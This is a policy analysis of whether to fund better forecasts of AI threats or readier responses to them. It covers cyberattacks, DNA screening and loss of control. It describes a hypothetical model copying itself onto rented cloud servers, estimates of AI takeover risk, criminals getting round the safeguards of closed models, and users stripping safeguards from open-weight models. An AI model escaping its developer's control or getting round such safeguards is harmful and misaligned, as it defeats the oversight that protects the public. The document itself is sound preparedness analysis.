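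Some of these proposals would be cheap and don't need better forecasts. In the loss-of-control scenario, several employees at the company can see the danger but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would solve that problem. Other proposals depend on forecasting. The proposed emergency unit would have to predict dangerous capabilities, and a plan with a trigger is useless unless someone is watching for the trigger.

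Wasil and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear safety, and offer no measurements of what such preparations achieve. Drills do give quicker feedback than forecasts of rare events. If a water company's staff can't run the pumps by hand during an exercise, it finds out that day, while a forecaster of attacks on water companies may wait ten years for a meaningful score. But a successful drill only shows that people are ready for the event they rehearsed. Britain's influenza plan, for example, was little help against a coronavirus.

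### Paying people before the flood

Aid agencies have measured how readiness affects the people it is meant to help. In July 2020 forecasters expected severe flooding in Bangladesh, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 poor households before the water peaked. It could pay that quickly because aid agencies had agreed beforehand which forecast would release the money. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared the recipients with similar households that the programme had not managed to pay. The recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

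Nobody has comparable evidence for an AI testing body. But the programme did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between recipients and non-recipients could explain part of the result. The study also compares early payments with no payments. To learn what acting on the forecast added, researchers would have to pay every household and choose at random which were paid before the flood and which after. If late payments worked just as well, the benefit would come from the cash, not from acting on the forecast.

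A false alarm would have done little damage in this programme, because a poor family can use $53 whether or not its house floods. But a regulator who withdraws an AI model after a false alarm inconveniences users and costs the developer money for no benefit. The Bangladeshi results are therefore a better guide to AI responses that would be useful even if the alarm was false. One example would be a fund that pays for extra engineers at water companies as soon as testers find that a new model can break into pump controls.

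### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a detailed case for spending on political will in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He argues that people already know of many measures that would make AI safer, but companies and governments don't apply them because most influential policymakers don't believe in the danger. He thinks they don't believe in it mainly because hardly anyone has talked to them about it, and estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk.

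His examples of neglected measures include screening synthetic DNA orders, which the US government's AI Action Plan mentions but the law does not require. He also cites the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management. The best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found at any of them would score 59%. This gap supports his case that companies could do much better with what they already know. But no company has earned any of the remaining 41%, and some of that may need research. The scores don't measure how much harm the practices prevent.

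Segerie describes the persuasion of a policymaker as a climb through four levels.

| Level | Where the policymaker stands | Segerie's rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Unaware that serious people see a big problem | The median senior policymaker he meets |
| 0 | Aware that serious people see a big problem | About 40 members of the US Congress at level 0 or 1 |
| 1 | Convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe | (included above) |
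| 2 | Actively pushing for safety | No count |
| 3 | Pushing for safety even alone or at some cost | About three |

In the comments, a professional policy advocate proposed a finer ladder, with separate steps for private concern, public concern and a first concrete action. Segerie agreed that it was better. Separating the steps would also help a funder, because anyone can check whether a politician has spoken publicly or introduced a bill, but private conviction is hard to observe.

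The 40 are members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it. Segerie reports that there were only a handful in early 2023 and that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent. If five members had spoken by early 2023 and the number had doubled that often, all 535 would have done so by about the spring of 2026. Growth from five to 40 by mid-2026 is one doubling about every 14 months. The faster rate may describe a recent spurt, but it would be unwise to extrapolate it.

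He also argues that the field employs too few advocates. The Center for AI Policy estimates that US organisations working on AI governance have the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. Equalising the numbers without hiring anyone would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy. The Center is an advocacy group that had failed to win funding, so it had some interest in the result. Whether there are too few advocates depends on what one more person in each group would achieve, which the ratio doesn't measure. The count covers researchers who study AI governance in general, so the ratio does not compare advocates with forecasters.

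Segerie cites European Commission meetings as evidence that advocates are outnumbered where it matters. In 2023 senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The imbalance is striking, but these counts don't show what anyone said or whether the meetings changed a decision.

### Does advocacy work?

Segerie's best success story comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI contacted members of parliament, persuaded a cross-party group to sign a statement about the risk of superintelligence, and set off a series of parliamentary hearings. If that account is right, a single salary bought a lot of attention. But nobody knows what would have happened without him. AI was getting a lot of news coverage, and some of those politicians might have asked for hearings anyway. Hearings also don't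 necessarily lead to a law, let alone prevent harm. The same two problems arise when forecasters cite their influence on a grant programme.

Better-controlled evidence on persuasion is not very encouraging. Segerie cites a study of deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold ten-minute conversations on people's doorsteps. These conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Climate consensus messages have a similarly small effect on people's own beliefs. Segerie concludes that advocates have to repeat their message through several independent voices, and he asks funders to stop treating such repetition as waste. But the study does not show that the effects of repeated conversations add up. Ten conversations might have ten times the effect of one, or barely more.

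He acknowledges that events persuade people faster than advocates do, and that Mythos and the meetings that followed it may have done more for political awareness than all the civil-society organisations combined. But he says most of the officials he met afterwards worried only about cyberattacks, and many asked whether it was just hype. He thinks a shock leads to good policy only if advocates have already explained what it would mean and have a proposal ready. This is plausible and resembles Leicht's argument about preparing for brief political openings, but it makes advocacy hard to evaluate, because years without results can always count as preparation.

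Segerie tells readers that he runs an organisation that does this kind of work and that they should discount his views accordingly. They should, and they should do the same with Rosenberg's defence of forecasting. Segerie also corrected his evidence after a reader checked it. He had reported that exactly one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance mentioned "takeover". The reader used a language model to check every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised the loss of control in other words. Segerie maintained that fewer than 1% mentioned human extinction or anything comparable.

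### What would more will be worth?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much greater political will would reduce risk. His Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to implement safety measures. In his Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development down. Segerie first quoted Greenblatt's estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and Segerie changed the second figure to 19%. The estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A fell from 38 percentage points to 26, partly because the plans were defined differently.

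These numbers are one person's judgement, and nobody will ever be able to score them properly because the world can follow only one plan. Segerie gives them weight because Greenblatt has an excellent record of forecasting AI capabilities, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-term questions gave almost no indication of who was right on long-term risk. The estimates can support the claim that someone who already fears a takeover should value political will very highly, but they don't show what a grant for advocacy would achieve, which depends on how much the grant changes the chance of Plan A.

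The value of advocacy depends heavily on the initial estimate of takeover risk. Suppose $100 million of advocacy raises the chance of Plan A by a tenth of a percentage point, and a takeover would cost $100 trillion. On Greenblatt's current numbers, the advocacy is worth $0.001 \times 0.26 \times \$100$ trillion, or $26 billion. On his old numbers it was worth $38 billion, so the revision makes little difference to the decision. But for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and expects Plan A to reduce it by the same proportion, about 58%, the advocacy is worth only $70 million, less than it costs. These estimates do not subtract the cost of Plan A itself, which would include years of delayed benefits from AI. The tenth of a percentage point is also a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

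Segerie writes that people don't seem to care about forecasts, but his case for spending money to build the will to act rests partly on one. He says that he and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who fears that hasty rules would lock in bad policy, disagree mainly because they differ on how likely an AI catastrophe is. If so, persuading people like Ball would take better evidence about the risk, not just more meetings.

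### Why voters make will expensive

Voters give politicians a further reason to neglect preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined US election results with records of natural disasters and government spending, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

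An advocate who urges a minister to prepare for AI threats is therefore asking for a political sacrifice. The minister has to take the money from something voters notice, and if the preparation works, there may be no disaster for anyone to remember. The problem is worse for AI because few voters choose candidates based on it. Segerie notes that only about 1% of Americans name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem.

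Political will that runs against a politician's interests also fades quickly. If persuading a minister costs $200,000 and the minister changes jobs after two years, the will costs $100,000 a year, and the successor may start below level 0. Even a minister who stays has to defend the spending in every budget against more visible needs. A law or a fund with an automatic trigger lasts without constant persuasion. That is a reason to spend money for political will on commitments that are awkward to reverse, and to be suspicious of grants whose only result is a minister's expression of support.

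The finding comes from American presidential politics and natural disasters, and may be weaker elsewhere. A company's board, for instance, does not face voters. Insurers can reward a company's preparation directly by charging less to cover a well-defended network, and regulators can fine it for leaving known flaws unfixed.

### How advocacy can do harm

Badly aimed advocacy can leave things worse than before, whereas a useless forecast usually just wastes money. One danger is that advocacy makes AI policy more partisan. Biden's executive order on AI shows how quickly a policy can disappear when it becomes associated with one party. AI policy still seems to have bipartisan support to lose. By Segerie's own figures, the members of Congress who have spoken about advanced AI include 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, and the committee vote on the American testing centre was unanimous. He nonetheless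 dismisses the danger on the grounds that AI policy is already partisan.

Advocates can also raise alarm without saying what to do about it. Segerie discusses the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that such alarm can intensify the race it is meant to stop, for example by inspiring people to found new AI companies. Segerie replies that advocates now have concrete requests to make, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for AI developers. That answers the objection only if they make those requests. He describes a joint submission from about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI. It named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading, and CeSIA declined to sign it.

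A third danger is that a willing and capable institution acts on a wrong forecast. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and it stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. The invented water company would lose money by acting on warnings if attacks were much rarer than the agency thought. Anyone who pays for faster responses should also pay to find out how often the warnings are right, and should prefer reversible responses.

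Research can reduce some of these risks. A lobbyist who commented on Segerie's post described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a research group, in which about 3,500 people read about one of several AI harms. People raised job losses on their own more often than any other harm, but reading about them was among the least effective ways to make people willing to act. People who read about the use of AI in war became more worried about human extinction than those who read about extinction itself. This account is second-hand, and the public may react differently from ministers. But the trial suggests that a modest research budget could stop advocates from repeating a message that doesn't work.

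### Does responsiveness have diminishing returns too?

Segerie thinks that advocacy for AI safety is far from saturated. Outside technical research, the field has about 45 organisations and 500 people, and to his knowledge fewer than five of its core organisations spend any time on the UN. By comparison, the UN's climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. Colleagues sometimes told him that an institution was "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023. At such institutions, the first few visits could easily be worth more than another survey of forecasters.

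But the climate comparison also shows that advocacy can fall short. Thousands of organisations have pressed governments for decades to cut emissions without producing enough political will to solve the problem. The first politicians to speak about AI risk were presumably also among the easiest to persuade. A funder who used the cost of persuading the first 40 members of Congress to estimate the cost of persuading the next 40 would probably guess too low, and would certainly do so for members whose constituents or donors oppose regulation.

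Extra money for testing capacity soon runs into a shortage of people who can do the work and will accept a government salary. Even with enough staff, testing has limited effect because developers partner with CAISI voluntarily, according to NIST, and no federal official has a duty to act on what its staff find. With $20 million a year instead of $10 million, CAISI could test more models more thoroughly. But unless decision-makers also had to consider the results, most of the extra money would go toward warnings that they could ignore.

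## Which AI threats need a better forecast, and which a readier response?

The decision to adopt a safeguard depends on a forecast only if some plausible forecast would change that decision. This test gives different results for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over AI systems, and for cheap and expensive safeguards against the same threat.

### When a forecast would change the choice

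Suppose a threat would cost $1 billion if it happened this year, and experts put the chance at anywhere from 5% to 40%. A $10 million safeguard that halves the chance is worth buying if the chance is above 2%, so a regulator can buy it without knowing which expert is right. If the same safeguard costs $100 million, it is worth buying only if the chance is above 20%, so the decision depends on which experts the regulator believes.

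A better forecast is also worth more when a mistake is hard to undo. If the true chance is 5%, the $100 million safeguard averts an average of $25 million in losses a year, $75 million less than it costs. A regulator who can cancel it after a year loses only that $75 million, but one who has to keep it for ten years loses $750 million. Waiting for a better forecast can also be expensive. If the true chance is 40%, each year without the safeguard costs $100 million more than buying it would have.

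In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by how much they depend on when AI transforms the economy. Some investments make sense whether that happens in 2030 or 2050, including technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums where countries can coordinate. Brundage's 2022 argument that many good policies don't depend on exact dates applies to these investments. Other policies suit only one timeline. Strict safety rules that start soon make sense if dangerous AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it isn't.

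Sarma and colleagues also say what evidence should prompt each policy. Security measures should be based on what AI models have been shown to be capable of, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, although governments need years to build the benefit systems to deliver it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast.

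Most of the investments that RAND considers robust would help a government notice danger. They would leave the invented water company's pumps as exposed as before, so a funder can't treat RAND's list as a response plan. Sarma and colleagues think better forecasting can help planners decide when to revisit policies that depend on timing. They are wary of automatic triggers because AI has passed professional exams and supposedly difficult tests without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. That argument has weakened since the release of Mythos, because the White House issued an executive order within two months.

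They also warn that the severe consequences of being unprepared can be used to justify almost any precaution. A $10 million safeguard may look cheap, but a hundred of them cost $1 billion. A government that can't afford them all still needs some idea of which threats are more likely.

### Planning without probabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues propose doing without that idea as far as possible. Defence and disaster planners already use capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies. Britain's national security risk assessment instead ranks threats by likelihood and impact. It leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, so a new danger that is hard to predict may never get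 a plan.

The first step is to build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes: loss of control, cyberattack, biological attack and the concentration of power. For each class they picked three either-or distinctions. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three distinctions give eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to fit each, preferring the more severe. They wanted to avoid the bias of an earlier American list, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

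Next, the team listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, together mean cutting off a model that people are already using. Raters then take each capability and scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

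They also score how effective the capability would be and how much harm using it would do, each on a three-point scale.

Finally, a government picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
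| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human survival |

All five rules use the same ratings, so ministers who change their priorities don't have to start again.

Mengesha and colleagues have tried this only in a small pilot, in which team members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They describe the numbers as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule, which suggests that a government could start on both before settling its view of the risks. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in just 4% of scenarios. Cutting off a deployed model satisfied it in 32%, the highest share.

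The pilot also compared what each class of threat required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological attacks, which existing institutions can partly handle. It was 57% for the concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios required few.

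If those ratings are right, a small grant for loss-of-control response may achieve very little. Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The whole response then works 28% of the time, and making one capability perfect raises that to only 31%. A response that needs two such capabilities works 81% of the time. In practice, though, one failed capability rarely makes the whole response fail, and more raters might have found substitutes that a small team missed.

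The ratings also assume a generally competent government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threats. US officials might therefore improvise less well in a biological crisis than the pilot implies.

The method also still involves judgments about probability. Counting every scenario equally gives an implausible one as much influence as a likely one, and someone had to decide which four classes to include. The method produces a ranking rather than a budget, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show when to invest. A finance minister comparing AI containment with flood defences would still have to consider how likely each disaster is. The pilot is more useful for finding cheap first steps that are justified under almost any forecast,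 such as naming the agency that would lead in each kind of crisis and checking that it knows whom to call at the AI companies.

### Cyberattacks

Organisations have had plenty of general warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws.

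*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July monthly release. Disclosed flaws are often ones that a defender found first, so these figures don't measure harm. But Google found that the number of exploitations also grew, by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

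A large bank can hire people to do much of this work. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. A water company has less money and less freedom to interrupt its service. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, that operators have to run continuously, have few chances to test changes and depend on old equipment. Engineers and a duplicate control system for testing patches safely would ease those constraints, but a more accurate estimate of the national chance of attack would not.

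The rush to patch software may have made patching riskier, so it no longer looks like an obvious no-regret measure. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite them as a sign that hurried patches are breaking systems, although the timing alone doesn't show that patching caused any of them.

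A sharper forecast could help a great deal when every patch takes scarce time and carries some risk, because a company then has to decide which to install first. Suppose the water company has 200 unpatched flaws, attackers will use four of them, and its engineers can fix 40 before the next shutdown. If the engineers chose at random, they would fix 20% of the dangerous flaws on average. If a forecast put three of the four among the first 40, they would fix 75%. Matching that at random would take 150 patches, almost four times as many.

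This is the best argument for spending on cyber forecasts, and it applies most to organisations that already act on warnings. In the earlier model, improving the hit rate became worth more than increasing the company's willingness to act once it acted on about 45% of warnings. A bank with a thousand contractors is probably past that point, but a utility with nobody to install patches gains nothing from knowing which to install first.

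A bad ranking would misdirect the engineers. If none of the four dangerous flaws were in the first 40, the company would do worse than by choosing at random. Google found that AI is also changing which types of flaw people discover, so a ranking based on older attacks may point to the wrong ones. Attacks are common enough, though, for forecasters to check a ranking within months.

Defenders also get some advance notice from the way AI capabilities spread. The developer of a closed model can monitor users or block them, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. So when a closed model first breaks into a certain kind of system, defenders can expect an open-weight model to be able to do the same about half a year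 later.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a general index of AI capability. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, so an average lag of six to seven months would have brought an open-weight equivalent by October or November. But Mythos was far ahead of the trend, so its lag may differ from the average.

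A more precise estimate would matter to only some companies. A company that can fix its systems in three months should start at once, whether it has four months or seven. One that needs six months would finish in time if it had seven, but if it had only four, it should also disconnect its pump controls while it does the work. Companies are also at risk during the lag, because criminals can misuse closed models if they get round the safeguards.

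Uren argues that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That is persuasive if the aim is to keep the capability from criminals permanently. But a few months' delay still helps defenders who use the time to patch, so the value of restricting access depends on how fast they can respond.

There may be no warning before an individual flaw is exploited. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the GLM 5.3 model had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. The main remedy is to deliver updates faster. A forecast of when AI will acquire this ability is no longer useful, because AI already has it.

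### Biological misuse

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an established defence against biological weapons. The manufacturer checks the customer's identity and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law that requires this. Nobel laureates, a bipartisan group of security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. Since leaders of the DNA industry are themselves asking Congress to regulate it, disbelief in the danger is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a law.

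The United States nevertheless has no law that requires every DNA seller to screen. The government began with voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In April 2024 the White House science office required recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy from companies that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the government's health preparedness agency. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind that framework in January 2025. In May he gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace it. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in a letter whether a replacement existed.

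The White House issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

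The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a future administration can change it. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Congress could close that gap with S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, or with a similar House bill. The Senate bill would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass them.

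Screening stalled despite broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a rare agreement between the parties and industry, but lists congressional gridlock and the limits of the government's jurisdiction among the obstacles. Firms that pay for screening also have to compete with firms that don't.

A better forecast of AI's abilities would probably not have prevented the delay. The government had written its rule a year before OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, and it ordered that the rule be replaced within weeks of that result. Doubt about the danger may still have contributed to the delay, since officials who thought the danger urgent would presumably have taken a 90-day deadline more seriously.

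The long delay is also an argument for better forecasts. The order of May 2025 takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months later. A government that waits for a demonstrated danger before it starts, as RAND recommends for security measures, could be more than two years late. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and wants several layers of defence in place before AI-enabled weapons become undeniable. Building those layers in time requires predicting which ones will be needed.

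Screening DNA orders may protect less than its supporters hoped. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 [Wang], 2026), a Chinese article based on a report in *Science*, quotes several critics of the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but warns that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 units from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that people can alter existing DNA without making it from scratch. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

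Some of screening's strongest supporters share part of this concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit that promotes screening, say that gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself because of new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments. They add that AI agents may be able to get round many current checks. They are working on screening shorter fragments and remain optimistic, but accept that they might one day have to give screening a lower priority.

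The most useful new forecast would therefore estimate how much each defence would reduce the risk, given the routes that attackers are likely to take. In the earlier biosecurity survey, the median expert expected DNA screening and safeguards on AI models together to remove most of the risk that AI added. That estimate came out in 2025, before the advances that have led Monrad and colleagues to change their plans. Asking the experts again would cost little and could change how a funder divides money between screening and vaccines. But if a new forecast wrongly led planners to assume that attackers would order whole genes, they could build an excellent system for the wrong threat, as Britain did when it prepared for influenza.

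Much of the remaining work doesn't depend on the answer. Under the policy, NIST must write standards and test the screening software, but only if it has the funding. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to 王. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines.

### Loss of control

Experts disagree about whether an AI system could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe, whereas criminals already attack companies and pathogens already kill people. Better definitions or more data may not settle this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. After eight weeks of debate in the 2023 experiment, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential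 catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried experts' was 20%.

Governments and companies have taken some precautions. Leading developers have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and the measures each would trigger. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures too. California and the European Union require reports of serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027.

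A report of an AI incident helps only if somebody can act on it. If a company discovered that an unreleased model had copied itself onto rented cloud servers, officials would need to know who can trace the copies, which agency is in charge and whether it can order the cloud provider to shut them down. Answering those questions in advance costs little and doesn't require people to agree on how likely such an incident is. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.12% could support it, because stolen models and ordinary hacking raise many of the same questions.

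The more expensive measures do depend on the forecast, and more money depends on a probability here than in any other disagreement about AI threats. Both groups should support the precaution described earlier, which removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, if it costs $5 billion. If it cost $500 billion, perhaps because it slowed AI development for years, it would be worth taking only if the risk of catastrophe were above 5%. The sceptics should then reject it and the worried experts should accept it.

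The pilot's results also support this. Most of the capabilities it rated were useful in scenarios that did not threaten human survival. The scenarios that did threaten survival added only four more, which were all ways to contain a system by cutting off its computing power, the model itself, its deployment or the infrastructure it uses. A government could therefore build much of the response without settling the argument about extinction, although according to the pilot a partial response might fail in the worst cases.

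More forecasting is unlikely to bring the two groups into agreement, since even the best questions in the 2023 experiment would have narrowed their disagreement only slightly. It may be more useful to find out where the danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which a group has to invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know where the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. If AI companies behave similarly, finding out which capabilities make a model hard to control could do more good than another estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

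Mengesha's own proposal relies less on finding the threshold. Companies, cloud providers and agencies would file plans with a public authority, saying what they would do in a set of scenarios. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. People can agree on such plans even if they disagree about how likely they are to need them. But a company could file a plan and ignore it, so Mengesha suggests deposits that companies would forfeit if they failed to act. Nobody has tried the scheme, and companies have reasons to resist it, because each would have to pay for its own commitments, which would benefit everyone.

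Acting on a wrong forecast could be especially harmful here. A power to shut down AI systems anywhere in the country would be useful in a real emergency, but a government could also use it against critics or competitors. A response to an imagined loss of control could therefore worsen concentration of power, another of the four threats in the pilot. Sarma and colleagues add that premature rules can favour large companies and hamper defensive uses of AI. If a false alarm led the government to withdraw the best models for a year, banks and water companies would lose tools for finding their own flaws, while attackers could keep using open-weight models that catch up within months.

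A wrongly reassuring forecast is dangerous too, because a government that built nothing could not assemble 12 capabilities during a crisis. Powers that are easy to reverse reduce the harm from both this mistake and a false alarm. An order to isolate one model for 72 hours, which lapses unless a judge extends it, does far less harm after a false alarm than a permanent ban. Officials could therefore justify using it when the threat is much less likely to be real, and they would have three days to find out whether the warning was right.
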